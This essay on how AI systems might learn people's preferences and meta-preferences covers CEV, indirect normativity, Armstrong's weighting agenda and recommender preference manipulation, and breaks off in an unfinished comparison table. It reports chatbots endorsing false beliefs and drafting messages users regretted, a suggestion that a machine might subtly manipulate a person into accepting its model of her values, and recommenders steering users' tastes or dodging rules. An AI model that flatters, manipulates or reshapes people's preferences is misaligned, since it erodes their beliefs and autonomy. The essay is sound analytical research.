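Real chatbot use provides some evidence that people approve of conversations they may later regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to express her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those that the researchers' classifier flagged as moderate or severe cases got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

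In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study shows that approval is higher in a kind of conversation that some people regret, but it doesn't establish that the same people approved first and regretted later, because it doesn't match these users with the thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case reflection might not change them.

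Regret was less common where the harm was arguably greater. In another group of about 50 cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that the chatbot had endorsed, and had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most of them still held those beliefs. If a machine asked them afterwards whether the conversation had helped, they would say yes. The researchers could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed many cases of regret. But people who never discover their error will not report regret, however long the machine waits to ask.

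Others have doubts from the start. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, kept asking for reassurance that they knew was sycophantic. They continued because the chatbot was cheap, didn't judge them, and was available when friends or therapists often weren't. Asking them to reflect would add little, because they had already weighed the risks. They might give a different answer if a friend were free to talk.

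### A conversation that helps to write the answer

People often can't say what they want in an unfamiliar situation until somebody helps them think about it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that uses a language model to give people this help. In their first study, 21 participants had to define "respectful" behaviour in a small computer game about picking apples. The game had four characters, each with an orchard, and participants judged whether the blue character behaved respectfully.

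The system first picked a few varied examples of play and asked the participant to comment on each. A language model then guessed which features she was using, such as whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others she might consider. She replied and could revise her definition if the suggestions had changed her mind. The system then asked about an example it was unsure how to classify. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

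The judge matched participants' own labels with 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue and 50% for guessing. In a second study, 9 people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. These gains are useful given how little effort the system required from people. Still, in the second study a simple neural network trained on 30 labelled examples from each person scored 79%, so a dialogue isn't always better than collecting more judgements.

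Participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people adopting definitions that the system had suggested, which would make their labels easier to predict. Blair and colleagues report that the system also did better when participants held fixed opinions, which suggests that its influence on participants doesn't explain all of the improvement. They could measure that influence by collecting labels before and after the conversation and randomly assigning participants different suggestions. If participants end up caring about whichever topic the system raised, such as garbage collection or fences, the dialogue is partly creating the preferences it records.

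That isn't always bad. A participant who had never thought about garbage may be glad somebody mentioned it. But rewarding a system for predicting her also rewards it for suggesting whatever would make her more predictable, and a company could choose suggestions that make her more profitable. A neutral tone wouldn't remove the influence, because every list of alternatives leaves something out. Asking for reasons also favours preferences that people can put into words. One participant in the second study made several hard decisions on "vibes", which a dialogue about features is likely to miss.

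Even without a conversation, how a problem is presented may affect which of their choices people consider mistakes. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment to test this for lotteries by varying how clearly subjects can see which outcomes of the different options occur together.

### Fred and the diamond

Idealisation avoids some of these problems by removing the actual person from the procedure. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an objective for a benevolent AI. He left the engineering as a separate problem. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give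 him box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a machine that would predict what humanity as a whole would want if we knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together and were "more the people we wished we were". The machine would repeat this prediction and determine which desires converge.

Each part of the formula changes people in a different way. Knowing more is enough to help Fred, and it would help a smoker who overestimates how much she will enjoy a cigarette. Thinking faster might help the subjects who couldn't see that they had broken a rule about lotteries. Being more the people we wished we were brings in second-order preferences, so it favours the smoker's wish to be free of her craving. It gives an awkward result for Frankfurt's doctor, because an idealised doctor would presumably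 have the craving he wishes for, and might then want to take the drug.

The order in which the same improvements are made can also change the result. Suppose the machine first tells the music listener how many evenings it takes to appreciate string quartets. She may decide that she has better things to do and stop wishing for the taste. If the machine first makes her more the person she wished she were, she already loves quartets when she learns how long it takes, and the information doesn't put her off.

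Someone must also decide what counts as an improvement. One adviser would send a confused person to a website about rationality and another would send her to church, each expecting her to become wiser. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that designers who want to correct people's preferences can't determine what counts as "full information" from a preference ranking, so they have to rely on outside judgements about what is good for people.

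### Coming to love string quartets

Fred is a poor model for the listener because learning where the diamond is doesn't change what he wants, whereas she hopes to acquire a taste she doesn't have. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration*. An aspirant acts for the sake of a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, and part of her aim is to grasp it.

Her current choices are therefore a poor guide. A machine that goes by what she plays will give her more pop, and one that counts the concert tickets she buys will find that she sleeps through the slow movements. Paying attention to music that bores her could mean that she wants to impress her colleagues, that she dislikes herself, or that she is at an early stage of coming to love it, and her behaviour can look the same in each case.

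Asking her to reflect helps only a little, because she can't yet describe what she is looking for. She might say that people she admires hear something in quartets that she can't, or that she would like to have something to say at concerts. Both answers are honest, but she may expect to outgrow them. A machine that acted literally on the second answer could give her clever remarks to make, so she would never need to listen to the music. She would probably object, although she couldn't explain exactly what was missing.

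More information doesn't solve the problem either. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies *transformative* choices, such as having a child. A person can't know beforehand what the new life will be like for her, and living it may change what she values. If Paul is right, an idealised listener who "knew more" would need to have spent years with quartets, because otherwise she would lack the most relevant information. But those years may have changed her taste, in which case she is no longer just a better-informed version of the woman who asked for help.

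One reason to defer to the listener's later taste is that she will have heard both kinds of music by then. Suppose the machine compares three ways for her to spend the next ten years. It scores an evening of each kind of music by her current taste and by the taste each path would give her.

| Whose taste | Pop | String quartets | Jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener today | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| After ten years of pop | 8 | 2 | 2 |
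| After ten years of quartets | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| After ten years of jazz | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each later version of the listener is glad she took the path she did. If asked, she would simply approve whatever change had occurred, including one the machine had picked because string quartets were cheaper to stream. Armstrong's addicts, who want to stay addicted but would never have wanted to start, are a more worrying example of the same problem.

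The likelihood ratio for statements also applies to later endorsements. Suppose 95% of shoppers keep a television that meets their needs and 20% keep one that doesn't. Keeping a television then multiplies the odds that it meets the buyer's needs by 4.75. Now suppose 95% of people who acquire a taste for quartets endorse the change if it was good for them, and 90% endorse it if it wasn't. Endorsement then multiplies the odds that the change was good by less than 1.06, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Regret would be stronger evidence, since it would double the odds that the change was bad, but few people would feel it.

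Earlier evidence may be more useful. After three months, the listener may still love pop but have begun to notice things in the quartets, so she can compare the two in a way she can't now and won't be able to later. But boredom at that point is limited evidence against the quartets, because it is also normal for someone who will end up loving them. To avoid relying only on converts, the machine could also ask people who tried and gave up.

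It could also look at how the change happened. Edelman and colleagues want models of value that distinguish changes that come from reconsidering what matters, which the person would endorse on further reflection, from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. This sensible distinction would separate a listener who learned to follow the parts of a quartet from one whose machine had paired every quartet with flattery. But endorsement alone can't separate them, since both listeners would endorse their new taste. Somebody has to say which causes of a change are acceptable. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the work on such models is still mostly theoretical.

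### Who watches the idealised people?

Indirect normativity, a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, leaves these decisions to people better placed to make them. A group of simulated humans in an ideal virtual environment works out, as well as it can, what human values are, and the machine adopts the result. The designer chooses the participants, their environment and the question they must answer, but the participants can choose their own methods.

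In 2018 Armstrong argued against treating the output of this process as the definition of human values. The simulated people might put harmful social pressure on each other, or their strange environment might twist them in ways that nobody has predicted. We can already describe such failures from outside, so he thought it would be a mistake to define whatever came out as correct. (He wanted a theory of human values that could be used to check the result.)

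A critic replied that the simulated people can also describe these failures from outside. They could develop a theory of what might go wrong, quarantine parts of the process and examine how the people inside those parts were behaving. They would foresee any failure that we can foresee, so the ones that someone could fix by noticing them should not occur.

Armstrong answered that he had come up with some of these problems himself, and that idealised people who weren't him might not think of them, or might do so only after they had altered themselves. Since other people would notice flaws that he had missed, the process would need a large and varied group. A larger group would increase the risk that social dynamics would corrupt the process, unless somebody designed it carefully beforehand.

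The critic asked why we should be better able to solve the problem than the simulated people would be. Armstrong replied that we understand the pressures on us now better than those on simulated people in the future, and that we agree more with our present values than with theirs. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical problems to the simulated people.

I think the critic is right about errors that the group can still recognise. If its members forget to consider animals or make a mistake in a proof, it should help that they will have more time and think better than we do. The reply works less well when the values they use to recognise errors change. Like the listener after ten years of jazz, a group that has come to value the wrong things may examine its values carefully and still approve of them. To prevent this, the group would have to set up the quarantine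 before its values began to change, and know which changes to guard against.

People could keep unaltered copies of themselves and give the copies a veto over new values. This would protect against drift into values that the original people would find repugnant. But it would also let the copies reject a value because they can't yet see the point of it, and people who aspire to a new value start out in that same position.

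## Models that represent meta-preferences explicitly

The table of tastes the listener might have in ten years has no entry for her wish to love string quartets. A designer could add that wish to the model as a fact about her current self, without simulating an improved version of her. Armstrong has proposed two ways to do this, which differ mainly in how much power they give to a person's opinion of her own wants.

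### A bias is whatever the person disowns

His first model, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, builds the reward function from the person's revealed preferences and a bias term. If we write the bias as something to subtract, this gives

$$R = R_{\text{revealed}} - B$$

A person's higher-order preferences alone determine her biases, $B$. Something counts as a bias if she regards it as one at some level, and otherwise it stays in the reward function. Frankfurt's willing addict therefore has no bias to remove, while the unwilling addict's craving is removed from the reward function. This rule is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a learner needs.

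Armstrong divides the things a person might disown into two groups. An *unendorsed factor*, such as a prejudice or a worry, influences her decisions although she would rather it didn't. A *decision desideratum*, such as consistency over short periods, is a property she wants her decisions to have but that they lack. He admits the groups overlap. For example, the report writer's decisions lack consistency, but we could equally say he disowns the influence of how near the work is.

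The machine itself may introduce some unendorsed factors when it models people's choices. Real choices violate the axioms behind a reward function, so the machine may have to add absurd causes to fit one to the smoker's record, such as the position of Venus affecting her desire for a cigarette. She would reject that explanation if she heard it, and the machine could then treat the supposed influence of Venus as bias.

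People can also reject a rule when it gives a bad result. In a story Armstrong retells, Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress tells him there is also cherry. Most people would rather not choose like that, so they have a meta-preference for ignoring options they don't take. But a dinner guest may choose the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If somebody else takes the largest slice first, the second-largest becomes the greedy choice, so he takes a smaller one. This breaks the same rule, yet most people would approve. The model represents their approval as a third-level preference for his choice over the rule.

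In Armstrong's model, higher-order preferences always override lower-order ones. If curing someone's procrastination would damage his imagination, a third-order preference for imagination can cancel part of his second-order wish to stop procrastinating. Armstrong would have liked to weigh the levels against each other, but didn't see how the weighting would work. He also wanted the machine to be cautious and stay close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about, but the formal rule ignores strength of feeling.

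The post is a sketch, with no algorithm or experiment. Its ultimate aim is a machine that formulates Morgenbesser's rule by itself, generates the cake as a counterexample, and correctly infers that people would side with the guest.

### Weights instead of ranks

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that does use weights. He explains it in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The agenda starts from *partial preferences*, which exist in the small mental models people use to think about particular situations. Someone going to the cinema might imagine watching the film with and without a friend, and prefer having the friend there. Her model leaves out nearly everything else, so it doesn't give a general rule about friends or films. Each partial preference has a weight that represents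 how strongly she holds it.

Armstrong acknowledges that locating preferences in mental models is a normative assumption. This assumption avoids the result about planners and rewards because it uses more than behaviour. It also gives him an account of lying, in which a person knowingly states a preference that differs from the one in her mental model.

The machine has to find these models mostly by asking questions. Armstrong restricts it to *one-step hypotheticals*, which need little explanation and don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. For example, it could ask "Would you rather have a cigarette or a walk after lunch?", but not just after she has watched a two-hour film about lung disease. It may also ask what she would want if plants were conscious, but it should give her answer less weight because her usual concepts may not work in that case.

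It then groups similar preferences, extends them to situations she hasn't considered, and adds them up according to their weights. Meta-preferences change the weights before the addition. A meta-preference can refer only to preferences at levels below its own, but it doesn't automatically override them. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

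Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 5 in favour of a cigarette and her concern for her health has a weight of 3 against it.

| What she thinks of her craving | Craving | Health | What the machine infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 5 | 3 | She wants the cigarette |
| Disowns it mildly, which subtracts 1 | 4 | 3 | She wants the cigarette |
| Disowns it strongly, which subtracts 3 | 2 | 3 | She doesn't want it |
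| Disowns it at all, under the first model | 0 | 3 | She doesn't want it |

The first model would take cigarettes away from the smoker with mild misgivings because of a passing regret, while the second would let her smoke. Weighting seems more sensible for her, but the outcome then depends on whether the machine subtracts more or less than 2.

An *identity preference* concerns what kind of person to be, such as someone who believes only the truth. Armstrong thinks these preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world, so he suggests combining them with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum. Suppose one future scores 9 for a person's honesty and 1 for her courage, while another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first future by 10 to 8. Taking the lower score favours the second by 4 to 1, so she can't lose nearly all her courage in exchange for more honesty.

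It also corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs. If a man wants to date a woman because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine records that he wants happiness and respect. It would steer him away from her if dating her would not bring him those things. But it does not correct bad values, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function.

Armstrong prefers this messy construction to *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person revises her preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree. He told the Future of Life Institute that very simple or completely flat preferences reach equilibrium easily. A smoker who stopped caring about anything, for example, would have no conflicting preferences. He thinks the risk of losing something valuable outweighs the benefit of a simpler result.

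### A robot with opinions about its preferences

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the agenda's procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs. The robot prefers the correct bin to the wrong one with a weight of 20 for cubes and 17 for eggs. It also prefers the correct bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, each with a weight of 12 for cubes and 9 for eggs. These weights are slightly inconsistent, since the two smaller preferences for cubes add up to 24 rather than 20, so the procedure finds the utilities that fit them best. Sorting a cube correctly is then worth 10.46 more than leaving it on the floor, and sorting an egg correctly is worth 8.60 more.

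The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, that cubes and eggs should matter equally. This moves each weight by 1 towards equality, so 20 becomes 19 and 17 becomes 18. Repeating the calculation gives about 9.84 for a cube and 9.22 for an egg. The gap between them shrinks from 1.86 to 0.62, and a meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would close it.

Another meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about the bins should count. It removes the robot's dislike of objects travelling along the conveyor belt. The preferences behind this dislike had together produced a penalty of 4.44 for letting a cube leave the room, but their individual weights were 2 and 1. The meta-preference reduces each weight separately, so it eliminates both.

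The smoker could lose her cigarettes in the same way. Suppose her craving consists of five wants, each with a weight of 1: the taste, the break from work, the company, something to do with her hands, and relief from withdrawal. If her mild meta-preference subtracts 1 from each, the craving's total weight falls to 0. If the machine counts the craving as a single want with a weight of 5, the same meta-preference leaves a weight of 4 and she keeps smoking. How the machine groups her wants can therefore matter more than the strength of her meta-preference.

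The agenda leaves the grouping to machine learning, and the toy model assumes that this works. The robot and its weights are invented, because a search of the machine-learning literature found no suitable agent that was transparent enough. The toy model shows that the steps can be carried out once the numbers exist, but it doesn't test whether a machine could get those numbers from a person.

### What "I want to quit" refers to

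Before a machine can weigh the smoker's wish to quit, it has to identify the wish. In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner says that we might mean several things by saying that a smoker wants to quit. We might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking, or that she has the feelings, and talks in the ways, that go with wanting to quit. We might also mean that, if she were training a superhuman AI, she would change its code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences.

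A smoker could fit any one of these descriptions without the others. She may talk about quitting every day but refuse the pill because she is afraid of what it would do to her. She may take the pill but leave the code alone because she wants to control her smoking herself rather than have a machine ignore her requests for cigarettes. Steiner thinks these behaviours share a pattern but no essence. If he is right, a machine can't simply look up the strength of her meta-preference, so the designer has to specify which behaviours count as evidence of it and how much each one counts.

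### Opinions about opinions

A smoker who disowns her craving may also think she is being puritanical, and then wonder whether that thought is an excuse. This series could in principle continue forever, but a machine can't represent infinitely many levels. Armstrong's first model stops after three levels of meta-preferences. Steiner has elsewhere described two ways to include the effects of higher levels without modelling them all.

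One approach is to treat each level of preference as generating the level below. Since the same mind produces every level, the machine can look for a *fixed point*, a set of preferences that a person who had them would endorse. Suppose that when the smoker's craving has weight $w$, she thinks it should have weight $1 + w/2$. Starting from 5, she would reduce it to 3.5, then to 2.75, and so on towards 2, where she would leave it unchanged. Her preference for health, which has weight 3, would then outweigh the craving.

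But a mind can have several fixed points. Armstrong's addicts endorse their craving only once they have started using, so the machine's answer would depend on which history it began from.

The alternative, which Steiner prefers, treats higher-level preferences as corrections to ordinary ones. This works if the corrections shrink quickly. Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 5. Her second-order preference subtracts 3, her third-order preference adds back 1, and each later correction is a third as large as the one before and in the opposite direction. The weight goes from 5 to 2, then 3, then 2.67, and settles at 2.75. But if the corrections stayed at 3, the weight would alternate between 2 and 5 forever, and whether she got a cigarette would depend on the level at which the designer stopped.

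A machine could patch its model of the smoker's values without simulating how she would improve herself. Steiner compares this to asking what someone would do if they were a better person. People usually answer from a stored idea of what better people are like, without imagining years of moral education. Patching would be much easier than idealisation, but the machine's idea of a better person might not be the smoker's own. A machine that had read a lot of health advice, for example, could apply the same patch to every smoker.

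Steiner offers patches as a way to think about the problem, and says he considered several versions that wouldn't work. In his talk, he compares a person's self-improvement to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, where she is recognisably herself but a little more consistent, or reach the ocean, where many different people end up alike, with no trace of where they started. He would like a machine to prefer the lake, but he doesn't know how to measure the distance, because a person can change suddenly rather than gradually.

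### Welcome and unwelcome changes

Like Blair and colleagues' dialogue system, a recommender has an incentive to make its users more predictable, even if that means changing what they want. One proposed remedy treats the way users' preferences would shift if they were shown random items as natural, and penalises the recommender for causing any other shift. Ashton and Franklin (2022) object in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that some users welcome the shifts this would penalise.

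If a listener asked a recommender to teach her to love quartets, and random recommendations would have left her loving pop, the recommender would incur the same sort of penalty for succeeding as one that had manipulated her. Ashton and Franklin argue that only her meta-preferences can distinguish these cases, and that analysing what caused the change isn't enough.

A user may have several kinds of opinion about her own tastes. She may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, which makes it a guilty pleasure, or she may dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. But having a guilty pleasure doesn't imply wanting to lose it in the future. Some researchers call a wish about one's future preferences a *conative preference*. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to come to enjoy them. A person can also have *preference-change preferences*, which concern what causes the change. She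 might welcome a change brought about by a good teacher but object to one brought about by flattery.

These distinctions matter for Armstrong's weights. A woman who calls cigarettes her guilty pleasure may be judging herself without asking anyone to help her stop. If so, a machine that subtracted 3 from the weight of her craving would be misinterpreting her remark.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for a user's consent before showing her something that would change her tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether they are right. Checking an inferred taste looks practical now. Asking for consent to a change is harder, because the recommender would have to predict how the item would affect her, whereas a film classification only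 has to describe what the film contains.

They say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without affecting her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too. They also concede that a recommender could act to change the meta-preferences themselves. If a rule forbids it to increase a guilty pleasure, it might get round the rule by removing the guilt, though they don't know how easy that would be.

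This is a position paper with no experiments. Its argument is convincing for the listener, who already has a meta-preference that the machine can learn. It is weaker for someone who has never thought about how her feed is changing her, because she may not have a meta-preference until somebody asks.

### Meta-preferences as limits on a machine

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use meta-preferences to restrict what a machine may do. The machine estimates a person's well-being over a period of her life and tries to increase it. The model tracks the state of the world, her beliefs, and several layers of preferences, from momentary wants to lasting values. Anything the machine does, including how it presents options, can change all of these, so it may use only policies that meet five conditions.

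| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preferences, added up over time, stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, she isn't too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where they would have been under a comparison policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences aren't expected to grow |
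| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the machine is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options |

The limits in the first three rows leave some slack. Kanwal and Tran describe an earlier, stricter proposal that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function. They think an agent following this proposal would often do nothing.

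The smoker example shows why the conditions have to work together. Her craving conflicts with her concern for her health, so a machine can increase her inner coherence by weakening either one. If it weakens her concern for her health, she may end up satisfied, and the result also passes the test of reflective endorsement. Limiting the machine's influence could prevent this.

Kanwal and Tran measure that influence at time $t$ by

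$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $\theta_t$ is her preferences, $\pi$ the machine's policy, $\pi_0$ the comparison policy and $d$ a measure of distance. They limit the sum of $\Delta(t)$ over the whole period, and also its size at each step. They intend the limit at each step to control how fast she changes. But $\Delta(t)$ measures how far she is from the comparison at that moment, regardless of how quickly she got there. If the limit is 3, it allows a machine to move the listener's taste by 3 overnight but not by 4 over ten years.

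Averaging can also hide influence. Suppose a policy is equally likely to raise the listener's liking for quartets by 4 or lower it by 4. If $\theta_t$ is a score for how much she likes them, the average doesn't change and $\Delta(t)$ is zero, although the policy is certain to change her liking a lot. A designer could fix both problems by measuring the change between steps and comparing the whole range of outcomes.

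Choosing the comparison policy is harder. If left alone, the smoker might still have a craving of 5. Helping her lose it would then count as an influence of 5, the same as giving a non-smoker a craving of that size. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention isn't adequate for addiction. They suggest the comparison should depend on the context, and might be a human tutor in the case of education. For the smoker, somebody would have to decide how much help someone in her position ought to get.

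The researchers also use "meta-preference" differently from Armstrong. His meta-preferences belong to the person, and the machine has to discover them. The researchers chose these five themselves and describe them as one possible set of normative choices. The model also includes the person's own higher-order preferences among her layers, but these can't override a condition. If the listener wanted a demanding teacher to transform her taste, bounded influence could forbid it.

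Kanwal and Tran offer a formal sketch with no experiment. They leave open how to represent the layers, how to measure conflict or dissatisfaction, and where to set the limits.

### Where the weights would come from

In the smoking example, the machine must determine whether the smoker's meta-preference subtracts more than 2 from her craving. It could, for example, ask how much she would pay to be rid of the craving, just as Carrera and colleagues measured in money how much people wanted to go to the gym more. Or it could give her a slider like the one Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built for values. But the weights people set with those sliders agreed only loosely with their questionnaire answers, and a similar disagreement here could reverse the machine's conclusion.

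The craving's weight is no easier to measure, since it may be 5 when she sees an ashtray and 2 twenty minutes later. Armstrong aims to capture her preferences at about one moment, but he also considers averaging them over a longer time. He notes that a short period overemphasizes momentary urges, while a long one leaves more time for drift or manipulation.

He hopes that these choices won't matter much, because many ways of combining preferences should all avoid disaster. A strong preference against killing everyone, for example, would pull the result away from any utility function that favoured it. This is some reassurance about the future of humanity, but it doesn't help the smoker, who still needs the right verdict on her cigarette even though either one would avoid disaster.

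Asking her about the meta-preference can also create it. A woman who had never wished she didn't want to smoke may start to when she is asked, "Do you ever wish you didn't want to smoke?" This can happen even though the question is short, ordinary and easy to understand, and so seems to qualify as a one-step hypothetical. If one wording produces a meta-preference of 1 and another produces 3, whether she gets her cigarette depends on the wording.

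In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong suggests using data that the machine can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. That would stop the machine from steering her, but she may have said little about her cravings in that year. He also considers using what she would have endorsed if asked then, but recognises that this brings back the problem of leading questions.

Many of her answers will come with conditions. *Conditional meta preferences* describes someone who would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but to give it up if most of his friends did. The smoker may want to lose her craving unless she learns that she has six months to live. A single weight can't express these conditions. Armstrong's agenda accepts them only if a small amount of information could fulfil them. Otherwise a wish such as "if I hear a convincing argument for something,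 I want to want it" would let a machine argue her into almost anything.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* questions whether people's opinions about how to combine their preferences would improve the result, since they often say things that would be disastrous if put into practice. It also criticises the agenda for relying on parts that humans design and understand. In fields such as image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, but larger models with more computing power later did better. The post suggests leaving more of the structure for a large model to learn, but notes that researchers don't yet know how to make such a model describe people in the terms they would use themselves.

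### Situations nobody has considered

To produce a complete utility function, the machine has to extend the smoker's partial preferences far beyond anything she has imagined. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that this extension is the hard part, whereas he regards contradictory, changeable and manipulable preferences as relatively easy to deal with. His example of the difficulty in extending preferences is an elected leader who starts to behave like a dictator. People have views about resisting tyranny and about accepting election results they dislike, but they may have no preference about a case that combines the two.

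One reader of the agenda said he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He didn't see how standard machine learning could find out. He suggested that people extend such values by doing philosophy, so a machine would need to learn how to do philosophy too. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do the task, but he thought the difficulty lay in an earlier step, connecting the symbols in a person's head to things in the world.

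The problem arises even for a preference for health, which involves no mystery about consciousness. In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the post's author points out that wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs to stay in their present state lead to much the same choices today. With better technology, someone with the first preference might happily become a cyborg, while someone with the second would refuse. A machine couldn't tell which person had which preference by watching them both jog.

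Another participant thinks this is an ordinary problem of generalising from examples. The machine could list every plausible extension of a person's values, invent cases where the extensions disagree, and ask her about those. This should work well for the joggers, since one question about artificial organs would distinguish them. The author replies that people give contradictory answers about remote situations, sometimes to protect their self-image. The method therefore seems most useful for cases a person can imagine clearly, where her existing partial preferences already give the most guidance.

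Armstrong suggests giving unfamiliar situations a small penalty so that the machine avoids them unless it has a good reason not to. This would favour a future in which our moral categories still apply, without ruling out a radically different one. In the example, the toy robot gets a button that stops strange objects from arriving. If its only goal is sorting, it has no reason to press the button, because it can ignore the objects. If it also aims to keep cubes in the room, and can't tell whether a glowing, shape-changing object counts as a cube, it may prefer to press it.

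### Preferences about the procedure

Some opinions people hold about how a machine should combine their preferences undermine themselves. Suppose the smoker thinks that no preference with a weight below 3 should count, and holds this view with a weight of 2. Applying the view excludes it, but once it is excluded, there is no longer a reason to exclude it. Armstrong avoids most such loops by letting meta-preferences refer only to preferences at lower levels, but he lists the remaining ones as unsolved.

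Armstrong is more worried that people are likely to reject what a machine tells them they really prefer, because they object to having it imposed on them. They might have accepted the same conclusion had they reached it themselves. He suggests involving the person in building the utility function, so that the machine makes a first version and refines it with her. He also suggests that, if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the machine to subtly manipulate her into accepting it.

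A commenter asked why the machine shouldn't let the smoker change the utility function when she wants to. She might learn from experience that changing it on a whim doesn't serve her well, but she would have good reason to rebel if she caught the machine manipulating her. The commenter's argument is stronger, because a smoker who protests that she does want her cigarettes may be defending either the cigarettes or her right to decide about them. If the machine lets her set the weight on her craving, she no longer needs to defend that right, so what she does next is better evidence of whether she wants the cigarettes.

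## Which source a learner should privilege

A smoker who can decide how much weight a learner gives her craving may choose a low weight at breakfast and a high one beside an ashtray, so the learner needs a rule for which choice counts. The simplest kind of rule ranks the sources and follows the highest-ranked one whenever they conflict.

### Choices first

The best argument for putting choices first is that people give something up to make them. A smoker pays for every packet, whereas anyone can say in a survey that she wants to quit. Choices are therefore hard to fake, and they capture trade-offs that people struggle to put into words, as Ellis and Huang found with lotteries. Putting choices first also stops the machine from overruling a customer simply because its designers think her habits are foolish.

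A learned reward function works well for small, familiar tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have no objection to using one for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict is the hardest case for privileging revealed behaviour. He struggles against the drug but takes it anyway, so a machine that learns from his behaviour brings him more. A less dramatic problem is that choices reflect outside influences as well as values. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

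The rule can also count paying for a lock on the medicine cabinet as a choice, but that choice conflicts with the addict's other choices. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict, so the designer still needs another rule to rank them.

### Statements first

Putting statements first treats the smoker as the authority on her own life. She can also tell the machine that it has misunderstood her.

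The learner doesn't have to take a smoker's words literally. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, discuss a robot told not to go into the water. Standing still would satisfy the instruction, but a person who wanted that would have said so. By the same reasoning, a smoker who says "I want to quit" isn't asking the learner to throw away tonight's cigarettes, because she could have asked for that and didn't.

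A learner that puts stated preferences first gives more help to people who talk well about themselves. Suppose one man tells his fitness app that he loves running but never runs, while his neighbour runs every morning and tells the app nothing. The learner would enter the first man in a marathon and ignore his neighbour. Once people know that the learner acts on what they say, they also have a reason to say whatever gets them the results they want.

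### Second thoughts first

A second-order preference seems to avoid both problems because it shows which side a person takes when her desires conflict. The unwilling addict is trying to govern himself, and a machine that supports his wish to refrain helps him do so. Following a reflective preference has the same appeal and also protects people from choices they make in ignorance.

But people can be ashamed of desires there is nothing wrong with. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a man brought up to think that divorce is always to be avoided, who remains averse to it although he sees no justification for staying married. People express attitudes like this in moral language ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they go against them, so the attitudes sound like considered values. If the man says he wishes he didn't want to leave, a machine that puts second-order preferences first will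 treat his desire to leave as the problem and help him stay. Armstrong's first model would remove the desire from the reward function, unless the machine also found a higher-order preference that overrode the shame.

Reflection may not remove the shame either. The simulated husband could give a different answer depending on whether the designer has him talk things over with his parents or with a divorced friend.

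Here is what a machine would do for the smoker, the report writer and the listener under each rule.

| What comes first | Smoker | Report writer | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|
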